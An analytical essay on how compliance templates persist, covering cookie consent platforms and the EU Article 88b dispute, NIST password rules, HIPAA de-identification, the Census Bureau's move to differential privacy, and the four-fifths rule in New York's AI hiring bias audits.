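Some of Waldman's interviewees had the opposite experience. One chief privacy officer wanted specific requirements to be able to tell executives, "look, we have to do this". A former officer described serving both regulators and the chief executive, who could shut the privacy office out of important decisions if it pushed too hard. Ambiguous requirements may strengthen officers whom executives already trust and leave the rest with little to cite when executives resist.

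The two accounts may also describe different parts of the same company. In earlier research, Waldman (2018) examined how the people who design technology products think about privacy. Many engineers decided privacy questions case by case and put speed and efficiency first, even where the privacy office had a broader view. A privacy officer can sincerely hold a high standard that never reaches the product. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview leaders, the people most likely to exceed the minimum, and neither set of interviews could establish whether customers' data was safer as a result.

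### What the two accounts predict for AI

AI meets the conditions under which Edelman and colleagues found the most deference. Outsiders can rarely observe how a model reaches its decisions, and a rejected job applicant has far less clout than a large employer. Where the law requires something as open-ended as adequate human oversight, Edelman's account predicts that vendors will define it first, in their questionnaires and certificates. Courts and regulators would then mention those documents, later count them as evidence, and eventually accept them without checking what they measured.

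Hiring offers a direct test of Edelman's prediction. Suppose an applicant sues an employer under Title VII, and the employer presents the bias audit that New York City requires. The prediction holds if judges increasingly treat the audit's existence as a sign of fair hiring, and fails if they ask what the impact ratio leaves out. The change would probably take years to detect, since Edelman and colleagues needed more than three decades of judicial opinions to measure it in employment law.

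On Bamberger and Mulligan's account, open-ended duties should strengthen companies' responsible AI staff, and detailed templates should weaken them. New York fits the second prediction, because its rule is precise and nearly all audits kept to the categories it listed. But companies trying to save money would also keep to those categories. The finding that responsible AI staff cite regulation to win funding fits both accounts, because law can get executives' attention under either one.

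Waldman favours clearer rules, which would leave vendors less to interpret. But vendors may then build only what the rules require, as some did in New York. Comparing companies under open-ended duties with similar companies under detailed ones would help settle the disagreement. A useful comparison would measure how often AI staff run tests that no form requires, and how often they delay or stop a release because of the results.

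## Cookie consent banners

The most visible product of the privacy compliance industry is the cookie banner, the box on a website that asks visitors whether the site and its advertisers may track them. Banners are a better test of lock-in than New York's bias audits because researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of banners against the law, and because the main alternative, a signal that the browser sends automatically, is older than the market for banners.

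Since a 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive, websites in the EU have needed consent to store or read anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. This includes cookies, small files that advertisers use to recognise a browser across sites. The GDPR hardly changed this duty in 2018, but it allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen et al., 2025) suggests that fear of harsh penalties set off the rush to install banners. Neither law requires a banner, so websites and their suppliers had to decide what a valid request for consent looked like.

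### How a consent platform works

About two thirds of banners come from a consent management platform, a vendor product that records visitors' choices and passes them to other firms. When someone opens a page, the platform checks the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds none, or the choice has expired, it shows the banner and stores the answer. It then sends the choice to the site's advertising software, including the automated auctions in which advertisers bid to reach that visitor.

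*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi et al., 2020) describes up to three pages behind each banner. The first has buttons for accepting or refusing everything, the next has a switch for each purpose, such as personalised advertising, and the last has a switch for each company that would receive the data. The median site in the sample listed 315 companies.

All those companies need a common way to read the visitor's choice. The trade association IAB Europe supplied one, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2020) explains in detail. The framework fixes the list of purposes that banners show and has a Global Vendor List of advertising companies, each of which pays €1,200 a year and declares the purposes for which it uses data. The platform turns each visitor's answer into a consent string,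 a line of characters that encodes a yes or no for each purpose and each company. For example, if a visitor accepts audience measurement but refuses personalised advertising, the string has a yes for the first purpose and a no for the second. Any participating company can read the string.

The consent framework has a clearer network effect than anything in bias auditing. A site that joins can sell space to every participating advertiser, and an advertiser needs only one program to read visitors' choices from every participating site. The framework also favored advertisers. Banners often asked for consent on behalf of the whole vendor list, including companies that had no dealings with the site. A company could also claim a "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that allows some uses of data without consent.

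### The Belgian rulings

Legal endogeneity, in which vendors' forms come to stand for the law, does not always occur. In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority rejected the framework as proof of valid consent. It ruled that the consent string was personal data, that IAB Europe had no valid legal basis for processing it, and that the banners described the uses of data too vaguely for visitors to understand them. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible with the firms that used the framework, fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan to fix the problems.

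IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels Market Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024, the Court of Justice held that a consent string is personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe could share responsibility for recording users' choices, but not automatically for what advertisers later did with the data. The Market Court ended the case in May 2025. It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but kept the fine. It agreed with the regulator that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was responsible within the framework, but rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions.

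The case ended seven years after the GDPR took effect, and websites used the framework throughout that time. But a 2023 version of it stopped companies from relying on legitimate interest to personalise advertising, one of the practices the Belgian regulator had objected to.

### What researchers found on websites

Hils and colleagues measured the growth of six platforms using 161 million automated visits to pages shared on social media. They estimated that adoption doubled between June 2018 and June 2019 and doubled again by June 2020. The platforms were most common on moderately popular sites. By 2024, according to the later study by Nouwens and colleagues, they were most common on the top 100 sites, so even companies that could afford to build their own banners had apparently begun to buy them.

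Hils and colleagues counted 38 changes to the consent dialogue on Quantcast's platform in less than three years, and found websites switching from one platform to another. So neither the software nor the choice of supplier was hard to change.

The 2020 study of designs covered 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, all of which used one of the five leading platforms. The study used three minimum requirements: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three, and 73 of those used Quantcast. About a third of the sites treated actions such as scrolling or continuing to browse as consent.

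The researchers then tested eight banner designs by giving 40 people a browser plug-in that inserted them into the pages they visited. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a strip on the page or a barrier across it. The sample was small, but three other experiments reviewed in the 2025 study found that removing the button raised consent by 13 to 30 points.

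For the 2025 study, Nouwens and a different team collected data from 254,148 sites in 31 European countries in August and September 2024. About 67% had a banner. A banner passed if its first page had equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing, no optional purposes pre-ticked, and a way to consent to some purposes but not others. Only 15% of banners passed, ranging from 3% in Slovenia to 28% in Spain. The most common fault was a missing reject button. True compliance is probably lower, because the researchers did not check whether sites began tracking before the visitor answered.

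The team found 115 platforms. Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust together supplied 37% of the banners that came from platforms, and their results differed widely:

| Platform | Banners found | Passed the minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |
| Complianz | 6,444 | 9% |
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |

Buying from a platform seems to help a little on average. The study gives separate results for 20 platforms. About 20% of their banners passed, compared with just under 10% of all other banners, including those that websites built themselves.

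The choice of platform explained 18% of the variation in compliance, against 0.8% for official guidance and 0.1% for a site's popularity. The regression appears to include all 270,369 sites that the researchers tried to visit, not just the 169,901 with banners. If it counted sites without a banner as failures, part of the 18% reflects only whether a site had a banner. A company that cares about the law may also choose a stricter platform, so the figure doesn't measure how much a site's compliance would change if it switched platforms.

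In *Markets for Consent*, Zac and Bechtold (2026) followed 32,899 websites in 12 European countries for eight months. Sites that adopted a consent management platform processed less personal data and committed fewer privacy violations on average, but manipulative designs were about as common in their banners as in others. Platforms that tracked visitors aggressively and had ties to advertising technology firms were overrepresented among the providers with larger market shares. The platforms therefore appear to improve basic compliance, but some of the vendors with larger market shares have the least interest in improving it further.

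Banners have also improved over time. Most studies from around 2020 found a reject button on fewer than 10% of banners, and in 2024 the figure was 45%. Pre-ticked boxes fell from about half of banners with checkboxes to 17%. These comparisons are rough because the studies sampled different sites and used different methods, but the direction is fairly clear.

Individual platforms changed even more. OneTrust's pass rate rose from 2% in the 2020 study to 41% in the 2025 study, which used a stricter test. Quantcast had the highest rate of the five in 2020, at 26%, but its successor, InMobi, had a rate of only 8% in 2025. Early designs evidently did not prevent either vendor from changing.

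### Signals from the browser

A browser could make most banners unnecessary by sending the user's choice to every site. The idea goes back to the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a language in which websites could describe their privacy policies so that a browser could compare them with the user's preferences. Microsoft built P3P into its browsers, but few websites adopted it. Nouwens and colleagues attribute this partly to its complexity and partly to the lack of legal pressure to use it.

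Do Not Track was far simpler than consent banners because it let users ask every site, with a single click, not to track them. Several browsers introduced it more than 15 years ago, but the advertising industry ignored it (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, netzpolitik.org). In the late 2010s, the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding, but industry opposition defeated the attempt. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage a user's consent across websites, but let websites ignore these services. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner had certified only one.

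Global Privacy Control has done better because several American jurisdictions require websites to obey it. The browser adds one value to each page request to signal that the user objects to the sale of personal data. That suits American laws, which mostly let companies use data until someone objects. European law requires consent before a site stores anything, even if nobody later sells the data. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study that found that, for this reason, the signal could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them unless lawmakers clarified the rules. A newer design, Advanced Data Protection Control, also lets users consent to particular companies and purposes. The Vienna University of Economics developed it with civil society groups, including the privacy organisation noyb.

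### The dispute over Article 88b

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make such signals binding. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, would have required websites to accept consent or refusal sent by a browser, an operating system or a specialised program. Users could have set their choices site by site. The Commission proposed to exempt news media to protect their advertising income.

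Germany, France and other governments opposed the article, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed it from its draft in June 2026. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text keeps the existing consent rule but lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring the audience for advertisements matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. This plan would remove some banners, but websites would still control the rest.

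Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against even this. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the German government considered a three-month wait long enough and wanted the Commission to assess the change's effects beforehand.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, and Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, share responsibility for the file and are working through more than 1,500 amendments. They disagree about its purpose. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection and Salla as calling for real deregulation.

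Google wants lawmakers to delete Article 88b. *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Google submission that calls the provision a "proven-failed architecture." The record of earlier signals only weakly supports this argument. P3P and Do Not Track failed when websites were free to ignore them, and Article 88b would have required all websites except those of the news media to obey such signals.

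Business groups have a better legal argument. In a joint position with other chambers of commerce, Lewiatan (2026), a Polish employers' confederation, pointed out that the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. A user can refuse tracking everywhere with a preset signal, but it is much less clear that they can use one to give valid consent to a company they have never heard of. Advanced Data Protection Control is an attempt to solve this problem. The objection also carries less weight because 85% of existing banners fail a weaker standard than the one Lewiatan defends.

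Publishers and broadcasters objected despite their exemption. Seven of their associations asked lawmakers to reconsider Article 88b and the companion Article 88a on cookies, according to Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model*. An exempt newspaper could still ask its readers for consent, but targeted advertising also uses data on what readers do on other sites, so the newspaper might earn less from it once those sites had to obey the signal.

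On 10 September 2026, 19 organisations, including noyb, the European Consumer Organisation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a letter asking for the article to be restored. They argued that it was the only simplification in the package that would benefit the public directly, and that Europe already had the technology and lacked only a law and a standard. In their campaign, Kill the Cookie Banner, they say that up to 90% of people click yes although only about 3% want to be tracked. Survey answers depend heavily on the question, so the 3% is less reliable than the experiments on reject buttons, but both suggest that people's choices differ from what they want.

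Even supporters of signals wanted changes to the text. Before signing the letter, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, recommended moving both articles into the ePrivacy rules and setting stricter limits on tracking without consent.

### Why the banners persist

Advertising revenue best explains why the consent banner survived. Advertisers ignored Do Not Track years before consent platforms spread, so the platforms can't have caused this. It wasn't a coordination problem either, because browsers were already sending the signal and any advertiser could have obeyed it on its own.

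Websites that depend on targeted advertising are therefore not locked in, in the strict sense. They would probably lose money if they honoured a refusal signal on their own, and many would still lose money if every site did so, though their visitors would gain. The banner is a remediable error, which Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, only if the visitors would gain more than the websites would lose. The public debate has lacked a trusted estimate of either amount. Kaljurand said that lawmakers were expecting an impact assessment on cookies by October 2026, according to MLex's *Digital Omnibus impact assessment on cookies expected in October, EU lawmaker says*.

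The evidence about revenue is indirect, however, and it fits some sites better than others. A large news site that hides its reject button has an obvious financial motive. A local plumber's site may carry no targeted advertising and still have a bad banner, perhaps because the owner installed a free product and never changed the settings. CookieYes, the second most common platform, has a free version and a pass rate of 8%. For sites like the plumber's, the vendor's default settings are a more likely explanation than advertising revenue.

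Tooling thus explains more about how banners look than about why Europe still has them. Its influence on their design is also limited, since platforms let customers change it, and the data can't separate a vendor's defaults from its customers' wishes. The advertising industry's framework explains less than its prominence suggests. Nouwens and colleagues detected it in only 11.7% of the banners that came from platforms, so most websites with a platform could drop the banner without losing access to a shared consent string. The framework may matter more in politics. *Questions for the Digital Omnibus*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, reminds the Commission that websites already use established technical frameworks to communicate privacy choices. Opponents of a new rule can use an existing tool as an argument against the rule even when replacing the tool would be cheap.

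Weak enforcement explains why so many banners break the law. Six years after the GDPR took effect, most websites still lacked the reject button that regulators had repeatedly said was required, and their owners had little reason to expect a fine. Regulators also contradicted each other on details. For example, closing a banner counts as a refusal in France but not in Sweden, so a platform that sells in both countries has to choose which rule to follow.

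The 2025 study found compliance 2.8 points higher where regulators had published guidance and found no effect from fines. The study cautions against concluding that fines don't work, because no complete record of fines exists and the analysis ignores their size and timing. Large fines against prominent companies may work better. In January 2022, the French regulator announced fines of €150 million against Google and €60 million against Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google added a "reject all" button that spring. By 2024, 63% of French banners had a reject button, more than in any other country in the study except Denmark.

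Market concentration could make enforcement easier. Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust supplied a quarter of the banners in the 2025 study, counting those that websites had built themselves in the total. A regulator who persuaded these three companies to give the accept and reject buttons equal prominence by default could improve tens of thousands of sites without investigating any of them. AI compliance vendors with many customers could give regulators the same opportunity, if someone checks the vendors' products as well as their customers.

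## Password rules and health-data de-identification

It is easier to measure how long a poor template lasts when someone has officially replaced it. NIST reversed its advice on passwords in 2017, and the US Census Bureau adopted a new way of protecting personal data for the 2020 census. American health-privacy law, by contrast, still uses a list of identifiers from 2000.

### Where the character rules came from

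A guideline for US federal agencies was the most influential source of the familiar rule that a password needs a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. NIST issued it in June 2004, after a White House budget office memorandum of December 2003 called for technical guidance on checking users' identities online (NIST, 2004). Other organisations were free to use the guideline.

The lightly revised 2006 version of *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk) measured password strength in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A password of eight characters chosen at random from the 94 on a keyboard has $\log_2(94^8) \approx 52$ bits.

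People don't choose passwords at random, so Burr and colleagues started from experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. They gave the first character of a password 4 bits and the next seven 2 bits each, for a total of 18. They added 6 bits if the system required capitals and non-letters, and up to 6 more if it rejected words and common passwords found in a large dictionary. An eight-character password under both rules therefore had 30 bits.

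The guideline's second security level allowed an attacker at most a 1 in $2^{14}$ chance of guessing a particular user's password. At 30 bits, a system could permit $2^{30}/2^{14} = 2^{16}$ wrong guesses, or about 65,000. In one of the guideline's examples, the system locks an account for a day after six failures and makes users change their passwords every two years, which gives an attacker 4,380 guesses. Without the 6 bits for mixed characters, the limit would be 1,024 guesses, and the same system would exceed it.

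The bonus for requiring mixed characters mattered, but it had little data behind it. Burr and colleagues admitted this and called their method a very rough rule of thumb. They also predicted that people would satisfy the requirement by putting a capital at the start and punctuation at the end. Organisations could have avoided the requirement, since a 14-character password with a dictionary check and no character rule also scores 30 bits in the same paper's table. Many copied the character mixture anyway.

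### The reversal

Thefts of large password databases supplied the missing data, and by 2010 researchers were using it to test character rules. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that the rules helped less than people first thought because users respond to them predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" when a site requires a capital and a digit, and "Password1!" when it also requires a symbol. Attackers try these variants early. NIST now prefers longer passwords, limits on guessing and a blocklist of common and stolen passwords. The 2004 template already included an early form of the blocklist, the dictionary check.

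According to Rolling Thunder Security, a security reference site, NIST wrote in 2017 that systems "should not" impose character rules and changed this to "shall not" in 2025. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also prohibit systems from requiring regular password changes without evidence of a compromise. They require passwords to have at least 15 characters when a password is the only login check and at least eight when there is a second one. The revision took almost four years and involved two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025).

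### How far websites followed

*Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular English-language sites. Of these, 45% still required particular types of character, 75% did not stop users from choosing the most common passwords, and only 13% followed all the relevant advice from research.

Some of the sites had built the old idea into software. In their blog post about the study, *Most top websites are not following best practices in their password policies*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan describe strength meters that rated "Password123" above a random string of 12 lower-case letters and digits. They also raise the possibility that security auditors are recommending outdated practices.

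Alroomi and Li (2023) found a different pattern across the wider web in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*. In December 2021, they used a program to try to open accounts on a broad range of sites. It submitted chosen passwords to each site and inferred the rules from which ones the site accepted. This succeeded on 20,119 sites. Between 14% and 18% of those sites required at least one character of a given type, depending on the type. Among sites in the top 10,000, nearly 30% required a digit, so the character rules seem to have lasted best on large sites. The program could not handle complicated sign-up pages, which may have excluded some of the stricter sites.

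Most sites without character rules had not adopted NIST's newer method either. Three quarters accepted passwords shorter than eight characters, 12% accepted a single-character password, and 88% accepted a password known from a breach. Only 1.8% met the mandatory parts of NIST's 2017 advice.

Alroomi and Li found that 42.1% of sites satisfied the lowest level of NIST's 2004 guideline, which they see as evidence of the "staying power" of old recommendations. But they counted a site if it required six characters and allowed special ones, and its operators could have chosen those rules without having heard of NIST. Only 5.5% satisfied the second level, which in their coding included character rules and a dictionary check.

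Software defaults explain more. The most common minimum password length was five characters, on nearly 40% of sites. Alroomi and Li checked 500 of these sites and found that 85% used the shopping platform Shopify, which had a default minimum of five. They estimate that if Shopify raised the default to eight, up to a third of all sites in the study could meet the modern advice on length. As with cookie banners, one vendor could fix thousands of sites whose owners may never have thought about password length.

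### Why firms kept the old rules

Germany provides better evidence about motives, though for a different password rule. In 2020, its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending that firms make staff change passwords regularly. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, surveyed firms after the change and compared the answers with a 2019 survey. Among firms that gave clear answers, 39 of 52 described a policy of regular changes in 2019, and 28 of 72 did in 2023. When asked more directly in 2023, 45% said they had such a policy. All the respondents were recruited through the BSI's newsletter, so other firms have probably dropped regular changes more slowly.

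Thirty-six respondents explained in 2023 why their firms still required regular password changes. Seventeen said it improved security. Five cited official requirements, four cited their chief executive or internal policy, and three cited customers. Four said they had no technical alternative in place. One said their firm was already abandoning the practice, but that "the auditor still has to be convinced."

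Strict lock-in could explain the firms that were waiting for officials, customers or an auditor. But the most common reason for keeping regular password changes was that people still believed in them. A coordinated switch would do little for a firm that sees nothing wrong with its policy. Such a firm needs to hear the evidence, and it may also need help detecting compromised accounts in other ways, which the BSI expects of firms that drop regular changes.

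The BSI also still suggests mixing character types, for example in passwords of 8 to 12 characters, while NIST prohibits requiring it. A firm with customers in both countries can therefore find official support for either policy.

### The payment-card standard

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard maintained by the card industry's council. Version 4 raised the minimum password length from seven characters to 12 but kept the requirement to change passwords every 90 days for accounts without a second login check, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The text of version 4.0.1 on WithPCI still requires both letters and digits, so the council kept the character rule even though it was willing to revise the length rule.

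A business may depart from these rules if it documents its approach as a "compensating control" and shows how other measures reduce the risk. PCI SSC's *Can organizations use alternative password management methods* sensibly justifies this requirement by noting that NIST's recommendations work as a set, so a firm that stops regular password changes without adopting the other protections may end up less secure.

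Still, a merchant who wants to follow NIST has to do extra paperwork that would be unnecessary if the council changed the rule for everyone. This is closer to lock-in than anything on ordinary websites, where an owner can drop a character rule without asking anyone. But adding a digit to a 12-character password is only a minor nuisance. A listing on the council's blog (Malone, 2026) shows a request for comments on version 4.0.1 in June 2026, nine years after NIST's reversal.

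### The list of 18 identifiers

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with medical records, but not what they do with de-identified data. It has always let them de-identify records in two ways, by following the rule's template or by using an alternative method.

The "safe harbor" route requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, contact details, account and record numbers, device and vehicle identifiers, internet addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It must reduce dates connected with a patient to the year and group all ages over 89 together. It must also remove places smaller than a state, though it may keep the first three digits of a postal code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Finally, it must have no actual knowledge that what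 remains could identify someone.

Under "expert determination", a person with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. The rule doesn't put a number on "very small" or require experts to be licensed. A clerk or a program can work through the list, while an expert costs money and may have to defend a judgement. Organisations don't have to report which method they use, so there is no official count, and nobody can tell how much the cheap list has displaced careful expert analysis.

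The best-known attack on medical data came before the rule. In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records of Massachusetts state employees to a voter list and picked out those of the governor, William Weld. She later estimated that postal code, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of Americans, and Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006. To prevent this kind of matching, the HIPAA list requires removing the day and month of birth and at least the last two of the postal code's five digits. When a team working for the federal health department tried to identify people in about 15,000 records that met the standard, it confirmed only two matches.

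The list protects less well against details its drafters left out. In 2017, Sweeney and colleagues reported identifying about a quarter of the participants in a small Californian study of household pollution, using data that complied with the safe harbor. Records of this kind describe people's homes as well as their health, so an attacker can compare them with property records. A fixed list can't anticipate every such source. These results show that compliance alone is a poor guide to the risk in a richer dataset, though they don't show that the list fails for ordinary hospital data.

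### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a different approach in 2006. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's record was used. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be a procedure that publishes a result with some random noise. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

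$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a rare disease. An attacker knows that exactly 12 of the patients other than Ana have it, so the true count is 13 if Ana has it and 12 if she doesn't. The hospital chooses $\varepsilon = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and adds noise $x$ from the Laplace distribution, which has density $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. The average size of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 patients. If the hospital publishes 14.2, that result is twice as likely with a count of 13 as with 12. If the attacker had put the chance that Ana is ill at 50%, they should now put it at 67%, which is the highest estimate any published figure could justify.

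With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's estimate could rise to at most about 52%, but the average error would be 10 patients, which would make a count of 13 useless. The same error would hardly matter in a count of 10,000. Privacy losses also add up across publications. If the hospital published a second count with $\varepsilon = \ln 2$ and fresh noise, the two together could raise the attacker's estimate to 80%. An organisation therefore has to decide how much total privacy loss to allow and divide it among its publications. The HIPAA list doesn't account for how many datasets about the same people are already public.

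Differential privacy can't easily replace the list, however, because it works best for statistics, and medical researchers often need individual records with accurate combinations of symptoms, treatments and results. It does give hospitals a better method for publishing counts, and HIPAA already allows it because an expert can rely on it in a determination. It is much less clear that a better method with acceptable drawbacks exists for detailed patient records.

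### The Census Bureau's change of method

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identifies anyone. In 2010, the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It later tested this protection by reconstructing individual records from the published tables. The reconstruction matched the real block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population. The Bureau then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data and confirmed correct names for 17% of the population, or about 52 million people.

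The Census Bureau had already used differential privacy in a 2008 tool for mapping commutes when it chose the method for the 2020 census. It kept state population totals exact and added noise to figures for smaller areas.

The change met strong opposition. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that random guessing would have produced many of the reconstructed matches, and that the test had therefore exaggerated the danger. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the method, partly because states use block-level figures to draw electoral districts, but a federal court refused to halt it. Christopher Kenny and colleagues studied the Bureau's trial data and found that the noise made it harder to draw districts of equal population and distorted counts in racially mixed areas.

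After such complaints, the Bureau reduced the noise. The total $\varepsilon$ for the redistricting data rose from 12.2 in a trial version to 19.61 in the final one. Since $e^{19.61}$ is over 300 million, the formal guarantee for the tables together is very weak. That guarantee describes a worst case, though, and the protection in practice may be much better. Swapping had also distorted the data, but users could not measure the errors because the Bureau kept the details secret. Part of the opposition was to a trade-off between privacy and accuracy that the new method had made visible.

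### What made the delays so different

| Template | Who can change it | Who had built on it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's character rules | NIST | Agencies, websites, makers of strength meters | About 7 years after tests on stolen passwords |
| Payment-card character rule | The card industry's council | Merchants and their assessors | At least 9 years after NIST's reversal |
| HIPAA's list | The federal health department | Hospitals, researchers, sellers of health data | Over 20 years, and still in force |
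| Census swapping | The Census Bureau | Bureau staff and users of its tables | 15 years after the 2006 paper on differential privacy |

The Census Bureau both chose the method and applied it, so its decision took effect everywhere at once. NIST could change only its own guidelines. Thousands of website owners then had to notice the change, agree with it and alter their settings, and most had no legal duty to do so. A regulator that can order a change has more control than NIST but less than the Census Bureau. That power helps only if the regulator uses it, and the health department has kept its list.

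Having many users didn't always protect a template. Redistricting officials and researchers depended heavily on census tables, but their objections changed the amount of noise and not the method. Many large websites kept character rules, even though they relied on them much less and the rules were easy to remove.

HIPAA's list has also lasted partly because the case against it is weaker than the case against the old password rules. Password researchers could offer a replacement that was easier for users and harder for attackers, while critics of the list can offer a stronger privacy guarantee for statistics but not yet an equally cheap way to release useful patient records. HIPAA's expert route at least lets a hospital adopt a better method without waiting for the rule to change, an option that employers don't have under New York's bias-audit law.

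## The four-fifths rule as a measure of bias

The impact ratio used in New York's audits began as the first step of a longer procedure. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate Title VII without intending to discriminate, by using a requirement that excluded more Black applicants and had little to do with the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures for employers who wanted to check their tests. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

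If an employer selects $s_g$ of the $n_g$ applicants in group $g$, that group's impact ratio is

$$\text{IR}_g = \frac{s_g/n_g}{\max_h\,(s_h/n_h)}.$$

The denominator is the selection rate of whichever group did best.

### Large and small numbers of applicants

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.76, which fails. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would divide it by its standard error:

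$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates and $\bar p$ is the overall rate, 44%. The result is about 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. An even-handed process would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

A larger employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 men and 3,700 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but $z$ is about 11.5, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. At the men's rate, the employer would have selected 800 more women.

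Small employers can also fail the rule by chance. If 100 men and 100 women each had the same 44% chance of selection, one sex's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about one time in six. Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 45% and 44% give a $z$ of 4.5, though few people would call that gap serious. An investigator needs to know both how large a gap is and how easily chance could explain it. The Guidelines let agencies pursue a smaller gap if it was significant in both statistical and practical terms, and disregard a larger one based on small numbers.

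The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If software passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

### What the ratio leaves out

Under the Guidelines, a low ratio was a reason to look further. The employer then had to validate the test, usually by showing that scores predicted performance, that the content resembled the work or that the test measured a trait the job required. This was laborious compared with calculating the ratio, which needs four numbers for two groups. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind of evidence, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

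New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but not to validate the test. The Guidelines didn't require validation either when a test had no adverse impact, so under both systems a useless test could pass if it selected all groups at similar rates. But the Guidelines required an employer with a bad ratio to defend the test, while New York's law lets the employer publish the ratio and keep using the test.

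Software can also pass the four-fifths rule while being less accurate for one group. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women can do a job, and software selects 40 people from each group. Of those selected, 36 men can do the job but only 20 women can, the number expected from random selection. The ratio of selection rates is exactly 1, but a capable man has a 72% chance of being selected and a capable woman has a 40% chance.

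Comparing applicants by race and sex separately can also hide differences between combined groups. An employer might select 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women then have equal selection rates, as do Black and white applicants, but the ratio of the lowest to the highest rate among the combined groups is 0.67. New York's audits would reveal this because they cover combinations of race and sex. However, finer categories contain fewer applicants, and the city lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The required categories also exclude age and disability.

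The ratio covers only people who applied. If an employer advertises mainly to men but screens the few women who apply fairly, the ratio will look fine. Courts can instead compare a workforce with the wider population, but they must then decide which population to use. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whom a court could compare with the women of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

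### The competing measures and why they conflict

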